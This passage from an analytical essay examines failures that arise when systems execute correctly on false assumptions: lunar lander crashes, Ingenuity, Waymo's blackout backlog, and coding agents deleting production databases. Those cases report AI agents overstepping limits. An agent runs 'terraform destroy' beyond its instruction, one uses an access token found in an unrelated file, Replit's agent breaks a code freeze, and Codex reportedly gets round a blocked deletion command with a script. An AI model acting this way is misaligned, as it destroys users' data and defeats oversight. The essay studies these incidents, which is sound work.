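The second lander, RESILIENCE, crashed on 6 June 2025 after its rangefinder was late in delivering valid altitude measurements and the lander did not slow down enough. Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* reports that contact ended when the lander was 193 metres up and travelling at 42 metres per second. ispace (2025) attributed the crash to the rangefinder hardware and ruled out the guidance software. Company officials said that the software fixes from Mission 1 had worked, according to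 SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025). Their statement is only modest evidence for the fixes if the lander's approach path crossed no comparable cliff.

Mission 1's computer discarded a correct altitude reading, while Mission 2's did not get a valid one in time. The second loss may not have been a hardware failure, because ispace concluded only that the rangefinder had either deteriorated in flight or performed worse than expected from the start. Deterioration would be a malfunction, but if the rangefinder worked as its manufacturer intended and ispace expected too much of it on the Moon, the case would be closer to Mission 1.

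ispace's *External Review Task Force Report* (2026) gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. Manufacturers generally sell such sensors as sealed units for use on Earth, mostly by the military, and ispace had tested and modelled this one only by its performance specifications. The report also found that ispace's requirements for fault detection covered the failure of one sensor of each type but not of both rangefinders. Draper's software therefore had no plan for what happened, although engineers had identified the risk and both companies' managers knew of it. The task force judged that management had misperceived the risk, mainly its probability.

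According to the task force, Draper had clear requirements and "delivered as expected". A Draper manager was one of the eight external members, so the finding is not wholly independent, but it matches what Ujiie said about Mission 1. The report recommended that ispace either hire more experienced navigation engineers or give Draper a larger role in setting requirements and choosing sensors. It also recommended navigation by terrain features as an independent source of altitude. ispace plans to add this to later landers and has created a division to oversee landing design from requirements to testing.

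### Ingenuity's last flight

Ingenuity's final flight, on 18 January 2024, also ended in a crash after the helicopter flew over terrain unsuited to its navigation system. JPL, the NASA laboratory that built Ingenuity, describes the accident in *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024). A downward-looking camera tracked features on the ground, which the designers had assumed would be pebbly and flat. This system was adequate for the five test flights they had planned, but by Flight 72 Ingenuity was flying over steep, almost featureless sand ripples.

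Ingenuity climbed 12 metres, hovered and began to descend after 19 seconds. About a second later, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. The helicopter probably landed with too much sideways speed, and the impact tilted it so abruptly that its rotor blades snapped. JPL calls this the most likely of several scenarios that fit the data.

SpaceNews reported that the same navigation trouble had already triggered an emergency landing on the previous flight, when the helicopter touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times the design limit. Its software had detected a problem and used its fallback, but a safe landing needed the same velocity estimates that the sand had degraded. Controllers then ordered Flight 72 as a short vertical hop to work out where the helicopter was. The risk was easier to justify for an experimental craft that had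 already flown for almost three years instead of the planned 30 days.

A better rule for rejecting readings might have saved HAKUTO-R, which had a correct altitude available throughout. Such a rule would not have helped Ingenuity, because its camera had too little surface texture to track. The helicopter needed a textured landing site or a sensor that did not depend on texture.

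## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Poor data impaired Ingenuity's fallback, an emergency landing. A fallback can also fail because too many machines need it at once, as happened in San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025. A fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions to wait for remote workers who could not keep up. Waymo, a sister company of Google, had about 1,000 taxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

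The fullest accounts are two filings with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses companies to charge for rides in driverless cars. Waymo (2026) answered the Commission's questions on 30 January. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, responded on 13 February with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed also on behalf of the police, fire and emergency management departments.

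### From dark signals to a suspended service

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then cross in turn. Sometimes the software also requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer, which usually arrives promptly. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement published in the days after the blackout, the company added this precaution early in its deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages.

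| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities | Waymo |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | A dispatcher sends out an ambulance, which a stationary Waymo car then blocks | SFMTA |
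| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a street near a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later | SFMTA |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports of trouble with driverless cars reach their peak | SFMTA |

The reports peaked after the suspension because cars already on the streets still had to park or return to a depot. Waymo announced the suspension of its ride service a little after 7 p.m., Mission Local (2025) reported, and resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

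Waymo does not explain why requests surged at 5 p.m. even though some signals had been dark since noon. The sun had just set, which may have made the junctions harder to judge, and evening traffic may have been heavier.

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. City staff first called Waymo about the car blocking it at 5:28 p.m., and at 5:55 they were still asking when a field team would come. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to the company's hotline for first responders. The calls totaled two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. A stalled car also held up one city transit vehicle for 41 minutes.

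The hotline had also failed during another emergency on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes without getting an effective response. At a hearing of the city's supervisors in March 2026, Waymo blamed the surge in requests from its cars for the slow hotline answers as well, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority. The blackout overloaded both the system meant to get cars moving and the hotline meant to help when a car was stuck.

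### What the count of stops measures

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the area without power. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and after the rest, someone retrieved it. Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

Some later accounts mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) described more than 1,500 affected robotaxis, and SFCTA made the same mistake. There were only 829 cars, which made about two long stops each on average.

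Waymo disputes that the 1,593 stops measure its effect on traffic. The Commission's definition covers any stop of at least 120 seconds in which a car "cannot proceed" without outside help. Waymo points out that some of these stops were unrelated to dark signals, since a car might have been waiting at a congested merge or behind another stationary vehicle. The company also argues that an expert would have to review each stop to determine whether the remote help was necessary.

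These objections are reasonable, but the count may also understate the problem. A two-minute stop and a 40-minute stop each count once, and the 96 per cent figure does not show how long the cars stood before driving on. The city cannot find out, because Waymo has claimed confidentiality for its detailed reports to the Commission. Comparing the stops with the 7,000 crossings gives a rough upper limit of about 23 per cent for the share of crossings with a long stop. That figure assumes every long stop was at a different dark signal. The true share is lower, and Waymo has not published it.

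The city's own figures are also incomplete. SFMTA found 42 separate reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes staff left many others unrecorded because they were busy with the emergency. It also concedes the effects of stranded cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout. Emergency dispatchers took about 40 per cent more calls than on an average day, and most of those calls were unrelated to driverless cars.

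### How one cause overloads a shared queue

Waymo has not published how many requests its remote workers received that evening or how long each one took. An example with invented numbers shows why the system could fail so badly. The average number of workers who are busy is

busy workers = requests per hour × hours per request.

Suppose a fleet has 300 cars, each car sends one request an hour, and a worker needs two minutes (1/30 of an hour) to answer. On average, 300 × 1/30 = 10 workers are busy. The company puts 15 on each shift to allow for chance variation. If requests arrive at random, about one in ten has to wait for a free worker, and those requests wait 24 seconds on average, according to a standard formula that the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang derived for telephone exchanges.

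Now all the traffic lights go dark, and each car needs an answer after every 10 minutes of driving. With enough workers, a car would wait 2 minutes for each answer, so it would send a request every 12 minutes, or five an hour. The fleet would send 1,500 requests an hour, which would keep 1,500 × 1/30 = 50 workers busy.

But 15 workers can give only 15 × 30 = 450 answers an hour, or one for each car every 40 minutes. Each car drives for 10 minutes and then stands still for 30, so on average 225 of the 300 cars are standing at junctions. A fivefold rise in the need for help has increased the time a car stands still for each answer from about 2 minutes to 30. If all the lights failed at the same moment, nearly half the fleet would be standing still within ten minutes.

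Erlang's formula is based on an environment in which requests arrive independently of each other. Requests about a broken light in one district and a badly parked lorry in another are independent, and the five spare workers are enough when a few happen to coincide. In a blackout, a single cause makes every car send the same request. Ariane 5's backup guidance unit relied on a similar assumption of independence.

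A company could keep 50 workers on every shift, but 40 of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. It could also call in extra staff, if they could start work within minutes. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper. In the example, if cars could handle four out of five dark signals without sending a request, the original 15 workers would be enough.

Waymo's spare capacity for remote help is hard to establish. KQED reported from the March hearing that the company employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country, or one for every 43 vehicles. If the 70 work in shifts, far fewer are available at any one time. SFCTA, summarising the same hearing, noted that Waymo's representatives would not disclose the ratio of operators to vehicles. Waymo did not increase the supply of remote help fast enough on 20 December, although one of the representatives, Chinmay Jain,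 later told the supervisors that the company analyses demand closely and can increase the supply to match.

### A dark light and a blackout

Each car's caution made sense on its own. A car that enters a junction by mistake may kill someone, while waiting for an answer normally takes a few seconds. But a rule based only on the junction ahead does not account for the delay each request causes other cars. In the example, every request occupies one of 15 workers for 120 seconds, which delays each car behind it in the queue by 120 / 15 = 8 seconds. This does no harm if the queue is empty, but with 200 cars behind, one request adds nearly 27 minutes of standing time across the fleet, much of it in lanes that buses and ambulances need.

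Information about the blackout would also have given each car less reason to request confirmation. When a car's cameras detect no lit signal, either the signal is off or the cameras have missed it. Treating the junction as a four-way stop is right if the signal is off but dangerous if it is on, because the cross traffic may have a green light.

Suppose that one signal in 1,000 is normally dark and that the cameras miss one lit signal in 1,000. Out of a million signals, about 1,000 are dark and another 999 are lit but look dark to the car. A signal that looks dark is therefore dark only about half the time, so the car has good reason to ask a remote worker. If a blackout puts out nine signals in ten, a million signals include 900,000 dark ones and only 100 that are lit but missed. The chance that a signal that looks dark is actually lit falls to about 1 in 9,000, so a remote worker can add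 very little.

These figures are also invented, but they show that the cars lacked a measure of how many traffic lights were dark across the city. A car's camera can detect only the dark lights in its view. Waymo could have worked out the wider count by combining reports from hundreds of cars. It also had simpler evidence, since power cuts had hit its own facilities by about 3 p.m., two hours before the surge. It began returning cars to the depot then, but only because of the trouble at the facilities.

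By the three questions used for the lift, the backlog is a case of correct execution in an unmodeled context. According to Waymo, the cars did what they were designed to do, and waiting for confirmation would have been acceptable at a single broken light. The false assumption was that remote workers would answer promptly however many lights were dark. A confirmation rule that suits a small fleet with plenty of staff for each car may not suit a thousand cars. The fleet's growth had probably weakened the assumption before the fire, since Waymo said after the blackout that it was refining the rule to match its "current scale".

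This explanation does not cover everything that went wrong. The car that blocked firefighters at 2:20 p.m. stopped more than two hours before the backlog began. According to Waymo, its cars were having no notable trouble with dark signals at 2:20. The hotline had also failed in June, so its problems did not start with the blackout.

### Waymo's fixes and the city's demand for emergency plans

By the end of January, Waymo had made two changes that address the missing measurement. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert so that staff can act sooner. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests. At the March hearing, its representatives said it had also improved its staffing for major incidents and trained more people to answer the hotline, but would not say how many staff it had added.

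Marking a region is the better of the two changes because it removes most of the unnecessary requests, but it depends on an accurate boundary. If the marked area is so large that only one signal in ten is dark, the chance that a signal that looks dark is really lit rises from 1 in 9,000 to about 1 in 110 with the same cameras. Staff therefore have to update the map as the power fails and returns.

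Waymo describes the alert as responding to requests about traffic signals, so it might miss a surge in requests caused by something else, such as debris on the roads after an earthquake. An alert based on how long cars wait for answers would detect an overload from any cause.

San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA, asked the state to require emergency operations plans that grow with a company's fleet. Companies would have to consult local agencies about the plans, test them in joint exercises and disclose the number, length and location of their cars' stops. Waymo had earlier told the Commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the rulemaking to address. It argued that its cars had recognised dark signals in the vast majority of cases and that it had already identified improvements.

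Waymo can fairly claim to have acted quickly on the specific problem, and a regulator could hardly have designed the blackout map for it. The city has the stronger argument about preparation, because Waymo's changes deal mainly with power cuts, while the city must also plan for earthquakes, fires and phone network failures. Waymo cannot test on its own whether a dispatcher can get a car moved during such an event. KQED reported that Waymo's representative at the hearing also would not commit to having the cars' software directly receive the fire department's messages to avoid an area.

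The CPUC has made little progress on the city's demand. According to the CPUC, Commissioner Matthew Baker set out the issues for the rulemaking on 14 April 2026. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), which Baker proposed on 4 September, covers exemptions, suspended permits, airports, purpose-built vehicles and the disclosure of each company's operational design domain (ODD), but has no section on emergency plans. The CPUC could vote on it as early as 8 October, and the proceeding would stay open afterwards.

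The proposal would require more companies to publish their ODDs, including a map and the permitted times of day, road types, weather and speeds. Waymo's cars were probably within all these limits on 20 December. The list does not include whether traffic signals have power or whether remote workers can keep up, so a car can be inside its declared ODD even when one of the assumptions behind its behaviour is false.

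In August, Commission staff also approved Waymo's expansion into more of Northern and Southern California. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars might block its buses and trolleys, citing the San Francisco blackout. Staff ruled in CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) that the objection was outside the scope of their review. They treated safe driving as a matter for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and referred wider policy questions back to the rulemaking. However, they had asked Waymo in May how it protects riders during disruptions, and Waymo described its incident teams, operational measures and messages to riders.

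The DMV acted sooner. Its new rules let emergency officials order a company's cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Sierra Daily News reports that companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds. The two-minute order will work in a large emergency only if most cars can obey it without a remote worker. Otherwise the order would send every car in the area to the same queue for remote help.

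A state bill, SB 1246, would add standards for remote operators and for technicians who attend stranded cars. According to CalMatters, it would also require companies to keep data on how they respond to fleet-wide emergencies. Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, reported on 19 August that the bill was awaiting action on the Assembly floor.

### Flooded roads and closed lanes in 2026

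A storm is easier to anticipate than a substation fire because public agencies issue regional warnings for storms. Less than a week after the blackout, Waymo paused its San Francisco service because of a flash flood warning from the National Weather Service, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*.

Waymo did not always suspend service in time. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that in May Waymo's cars drove on flooded roads during storms, and footage from Atlanta showed one standing in water almost up to its headlights. Recognising a flooded road is part of driving in the rain, so this was most likely an ordinary performance failure. It would be more like the blackout case if Waymo had deliberately allowed its cars to drive through standing water on the assumption that the water would be shallow.

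Waymo also paused its freeway rides in May because of trouble in construction zones. In June, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen cases of its cars entering closed freeway work zones. It later resumed the rides, but on 5 November three of its cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

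The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident had caused no injuries or collisions. The company also restricted its freeway service in other states. To resume in California, it has to show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes.

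The incursions into closed lanes were performance failures, because staying out of closed lanes is part of driving on a freeway. The recall shows that Waymo did not regard the behaviour as acceptable, even if the trained system behaved as it had in testing and the tests had included too few closures of this kind. By November, Waymo had known about the problem for months. The attempt to pass the police was probably also a performance failure, since drivers have to respond to police vehicles wherever they meet them.

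The storm of 18 November 2026 is harder to classify. Waymo had tracked it in advance and reduced the number of cars on the road, then paused its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Several cars still caused traffic jams on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). On Oak Street, where water was spouting from manholes, one stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*).

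"Malfunction", the Machine Record's label for the whole event, does not suit the car on Oak Street. A careful designer would want a car to stop before deep water, and on an otherwise open road other drivers could have gone around it. As in the blackout, the harm came from the assumption that a car can wait where it stops without getting in anyone's way. But if the lane was safe to use and the software failed to recognise this, the case was a performance failure. The public accounts do not show which it was. A second car, disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street, may have malfunctioned if water damaged it.

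Unlike in the blackout, Waymo had the regional information beforehand. It chose to run fewer cars, which reduces the number that can get stuck but doesn't help a car that meets a flooded street. For the next storm, Waymo agreed to withdraw its whole San Francisco fleet before the heavy rain and unusually high tides forecast for the following week (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). The pause began at 4 a.m. on 23 November with no end date (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). It kept the cars from blocking flooded streets but left the city without the service.

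## A coding agent, a missing state file and a deleted production database

Terraform, a program that sets up and removes rented computing equipment, keeps an inventory of the equipment it manages and acts on whatever inventory is in place. On 26 February 2026, a coding agent, a program in which a language model runs commands for its user, ran a Terraform command with the wrong inventory in place. The command deleted the course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering and machine learning, along with its database and backups.

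### How Terraform decides what to create and destroy

A Terraform user writes a configuration, which describes the servers, databases and networks that should exist. Terraform creates them at a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and records each one in a state file. The configuration may name a database "courses", while AWS assigns it a different identifier, and the state file links the two. *Purpose of Terraform State*, published by Terraform's developer, HashiCorp, explains that early prototypes labelled the objects instead, but not every kind of object can carry a label.

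The "plan" command lists the differences between the configuration and the recorded objects, and "apply" carries out the changes. According to phoenixNAP's *terraform destroy Command*, "destroy" removes everything that the current state file manages.

A state file is a stored record of infrastructure, and it may not match what is running. HashiCorp's *State* says that Terraform updates the file from the real infrastructure before every operation. But that update covers only the objects already in the file. If the file is empty, Terraform has nothing to look up, however much infrastructure is running.

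Suppose an AWS account holds a production database and an unwanted duplicate server. One state file lists only the duplicate, and an older one lists only the database. The user types "terraform destroy" in a folder that contains one of these files.

| State file in the folder | Objects listed | Objects removed | Objects left running |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Duplicate server | Duplicate server | Production database |
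| Old | Production database | Production database | Duplicate server |

The command is harmless with the new file but disastrous with the old one, and using the old one also leaves the duplicate in place. Yet both files are accurate, because each lists an object that exists. An empty file causes the opposite problem, because "apply" then builds a second database beside the first if the configuration calls for the database.

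### The evening of 26 February

Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another website to AWS. He wanted the site to share the course platform's private network, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it. He had also changed computers, and the platform's state file was still on the old one.

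At about 10 p.m. the agent ran "plan" and then "apply". Grigorev recalled in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that the plan listed about a hundred new objects where he expected five or six. He had let the agent act without asking his permission, so it was already creating them when he noticed the number. He stopped it and learned that Terraform had no record of any existing infrastructure and that the agent had already created some duplicates.

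He told the agent to identify the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. According to the interview, he also told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. Thinking the clean-up was over, he pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the new objects with the old ones.

While the agent was still deleting the duplicates, it unpacked the archive, and the old state file replaced the new one without Grigorev noticing. The agent then wrote that it would switch to "terraform destroy", because Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it run. By about 11 p.m. the command had deleted the database, the private network and the servers.

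The nightly snapshots of the database were also gone. Grigorev had not known that AWS deletes a managed database's automated backups along with the database. He upgraded to a support plan that added about 10 per cent to his bill, and AWS staff found a copy that was not visible from his account. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. The table of students' submitted answers alone held 1,943,200 rows.

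### Why the agent's part is only partly correct execution

Terraform's own behaviour passes all three questions from the lift example. It removed what the state file in the folder listed, as its specification requires. The same command would have been fine with the new state file there instead. The false assumption was that the state file in the folder listed only the duplicates, and anyone could have checked that by opening it.

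At 10 p.m. the state file was wrong, because it was empty while a whole platform was running. An hour later the file described production correctly, which is why the command could find production and delete it. This time the agent and Grigorev had made a wrong assumption about the file.

The agent is a harder case. Its reason for changing methods had been sound until it unpacked the archive. The first method deleted objects the agent had picked out individually, while the second deleted whatever the file listed, which assumed that the file listed only things meant to be deleted. Unpacking the archive had made that assumption false, and the evidence was in the agent's command record. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* describes a preview, "terraform plan -destroy", that shows what would be deleted without deleting anything. Running it first would have shown the production database among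 the objects to be deleted.

Grigorev had asked the agent to remove only the duplicates. He later accepted a new method, but he did not agree to the removal of anything else. The agent therefore failed question 1 when judged against his instruction. It is unknown whether it also departed from the behaviour that Anthropic had trained and tested. In this accident, Terraform executed correctly, and the agent made the ordinary mistake of not checking its work. The agent's good advice about separate infrastructure doesn't change this, because it concerned an earlier decision.

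Some evidence suggests that current agents do not make this mistake every time. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt reported incidents offline and ran agents on them. They classify the DataTalks.Club deletion as a "wrong target". In a rebuilt case of "terraform destroy" with an old state file, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI each caused no harm in three sessions. With so few sessions, the formula the study uses for such limits still allows a failure rate of up to 56 per cent. Public reports also tend to leave out the conversation before the harmful step, which in the DataTalks.Club case included the missing file, the half-finished clean-up and the archive.

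### What each remedy would have changed

Grigorev put most of his safeguards in place while he waited for AWS. They fall under the three defences introduced in the lift example, though some fit more than one.

| Remedy | Kind | Likely effect on 26 February |
|---|---|---|
| Separate Terraform project for the new site | Specification | The agent would have had no need of the platform's state file |
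| Terraform setting that forbids destroying the database | Specification | Terraform would have refused to delete the database |
| State file in shared online storage | Environment monitoring | Terraform would have found the platform at 10 p.m. and built no duplicates |
| Nightly test that restores a backup and queries it | Environment monitoring | A recent working copy would probably have survived |
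| Deletion protection in AWS | Operational control | AWS would have refused to delete the database |
| Backups outside both Terraform and the database | Operational control | The deletion would have gone ahead, but recovery would have been faster |
| Grigorev reads every plan and runs every command | Operational control | The plan would have listed the production database |

Grigorev calls sharing the state file the most important change, and it does remove the condition that started the trouble. But it doesn't protect against a careless "destroy". If one project covers both sites, an accurate shared file lists the production database, so the command would target it. The separate project and the deletion protection are needed to guard against that risk.

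Reading the plan is a safeguard only if the command waits for someone to read it. Grigorev saw the hundred objects at 10 p.m., too late to prevent the first duplicates. Terraform normally asks for approval before it destroys anything, but Grigorev's timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command. According to the manual page on Mintlify, this option skips the approval step. The agent's permission prompts were also switched off, so neither program was set to wait for approval.

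Deletion protection works even if nobody notices a problem at the time. Grigorev points out that someone can still switch it off from the command line, but that takes a separate, deliberate step. An agent with enough permissions could take that step too. Grigorev repeats a story from social media in which Codex, blocked from using a deletion command, wrote a Python script that did the same thing. The story is second-hand, but Wang and colleagues also found that checks on the form of an action let some harm through when the same action took another form. Grigorev concludes that for serious systems the agent should have no access to production.

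He did not go that far himself, telling Rootly that a separate AWS account for production would suit a team but would be too much overhead for one person. Running every command by hand also takes up some of the time that the agent was supposed to save. For a small site, deletion protection and an independent backup are the better choice, because together they protect against the worst outcome and need little attention afterwards.

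### Was it Grigorev's fault?

"This incident was my fault," Grigorev wrote, and he told Rootly that he did not blame Claude. He had good grounds for this, since he rejected the agent's advice, turned off its permission prompts and gave it the archive before checking that the clean-up was done. He read the proposal to run "destroy" and let the agent go ahead. He had never tested the whole process of restoring a backup. He also teaches Terraform, and says that if he had been working by hand, he would not have unpacked a production state file into the working folder and run "destroy". Only he could have known at the start that the state file was on another computer.

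His verdict leaves out some of what the agent and AWS contributed. The agent had unpacked the archive, so its record held a fact that he lacked when he accepted its proposal. The proposal mentioned only the resources that Terraform had created, and did not list what would be deleted. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 207 incidents and exploits involving damage to files, concludes that neither users nor agents can reliably recognise the effects of the agents' commands. If so, a person's approval of a command is weak evidence that they understood what it would do. AWS deleted the backups along with the database, which defeats much of the purpose of having backups.

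*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 records, treats agent failures as "system failures" in which the model's behaviour combines with its credentials, tools and delegated authority. That describes this accident better than blaming one person does, though it is less convenient for companies that sell agents. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that Amazon attributed an AWS outage to "user error" after its engineers had let its own coding tool, Kiro, make changes.

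Grigorev is right that he could have prevented the loss most easily, by turning on a setting he already had the authority to change, but that doesn't mean the agent did its job. An experienced contractor who swapped one inventory list for another and then demolished everything on the new one would share the blame, even if the owner was watching. How to divide responsibility in general should be considered across all the cases.

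### PocketOS, iCloud and other agent incidents

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database two months later. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds with a single request to the hosting company Railway.

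The agent had found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also be used to delete data, according to a passage quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*. Railway's system handled the valid token as designed. A deletion made from Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, but one requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by programs, Tom's Hardware reported.

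As with Terraform, the infrastructure executed correctly on a false assumption, in this case that the token could change only domains. The agent strayed further from correct execution than Claude Code did, because it used a token from an unrelated file, which is hard to defend as part of the task. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed safety rules it had violated, but this is poor evidence because a model can produce such a confession whatever happened.

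Crane reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Grigorev. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that he put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model, especially the missing confirmation step and the storage of backups in the same volume as the live data. The headline of Baba Aissa (2026), *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault"), suggests that many commenters blamed Crane instead. In both accidents, the backups depended on what they were meant to replace, so one command deleted the live data and the backups.

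A case involving Apple's iCloud storage fits the category better. A Mac can move a file's contents to iCloud and keep only a placeholder on its own disk. Wang and colleagues cite a bug report in which Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for desktop work, was reorganising a user's documents. It copied the placeholders to a new folder and then deleted the originals, and the contents were lost. Copying files and then deleting the originals is a normal way to move them, but it relies on the contents being on the disk, and some of these were only in iCloud.

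When Wang and colleagues rebuilt this case, Codex CLI and Claude Code each destroyed the files in all three of their sessions. Neither lost any files in control sessions without the hazard. The mistake was therefore repeatable, although a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did not make it. The researchers also examined 164 harmful sessions by two models across the rebuilt incidents. In 64 of them, the agent had already read output that revealed the danger, such as a list of zero-byte placeholders. The agent did not mention the danger before acting in any of the 164 sessions.

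Other well-known deletions fit less well or not at all. In July 2025, Google's Gemini CLI failed to create a folder but moved a user's files as though the folder existed, so the files overwrote one another, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*. The move commands worked correctly, but the agent had misread the result of its previous command. The same month, Replit's agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period in which its user had forbidden changes. The deletion broke an explicit instruction, so question 1 excludes it. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive responded by separating development databases from production ones. This remedy works whether an agent disobeys or misunderstands.

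Incident counts give only a rough idea of how common this pattern is. Wang and colleagues found 72 publicly reported incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 in which an agent's decision caused real harm, and 62 of them involved no attacker. In 23 of the 72, the agent acted on the wrong target. In another 21, it took a drastic step without the confirmation or limit that a human process would require, and in another 17, it left the scope of its task or broke an explicit instruction. Correct execution is most likely in the first two groups, but each case would need to be examined as closely as DataTalks.Club, which proved to be only a partial fit.

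In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 problem reports about coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures during ordinary work, 170 of which involved lost data. Constraint violations were among the most common failures, so many of these agents did not do what their users had specified. Neither study counts the sessions where nothing went wrong, and people are more likely to report a deleted database than a near miss.

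## Experiments that change an agent's environment without telling it

Experiments can measure how often an agent copes with a changed environment, which incident reports rarely show. Researchers give an agent the same task twice, once in the environment it expects and once after an unannounced change, and compare the results. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, did this with seven language models working at a computer's command line.

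### How AGNI breaks one assumption

Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection (AGNI) starts from a successful run. Suppose a task asks for a file, and the agent saves it in the folder /workspace. The run depended on write access to that folder, which the instructions never mentioned. AGNI makes the folder read-only and leaves the instructions and the test for success unchanged. An agent that saves the file in the usual way now fails, but it can still complete the task, for instance by restoring write access first.

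AGNI relies mainly on a language model, GPT-5.5 (April 2026), to build these tasks. The model attempts each original task eight times, and AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds. The model then lists the assumptions behind the attempts, proposes changes that would break one of them, and builds the altered environment. A change may affect what the agent can see, which tools it has, what it is allowed to do, or how its commands behave.

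Many random changes would make no difference, and others would make the task impossible, so AGNI checks each one. It keeps a change only if the original solution fails in the altered environment, a revised solution works there, and GPT-5.5 solves the altered task at least once in eight fresh attempts. It discards the change if GPT-5.5 tries to cheat the test in any attempt.

These checks answer two of the three questions from the lift example in advance. The original solution was acceptable in the original environment, and AGNI records which assumption is now false. The third question, whether the agent departs from its specification, is less clear. A script that repeats the old solution executes correctly and fails only because the folder has changed. But an agent that sees an error message and carries on has made its own mistake, much as Claude Code did at DataTalks.Club when it did not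 check which state file was in place.

### How far success fell

Singh and colleagues used 140 pairs of original and altered tasks from a collection called Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. They ran each model five times on every task. The table gives the percentage of runs that succeeded on the original tasks and on the altered ones.

| Model | Date | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
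|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | April 2026 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | July 2026 | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | August 2025 | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
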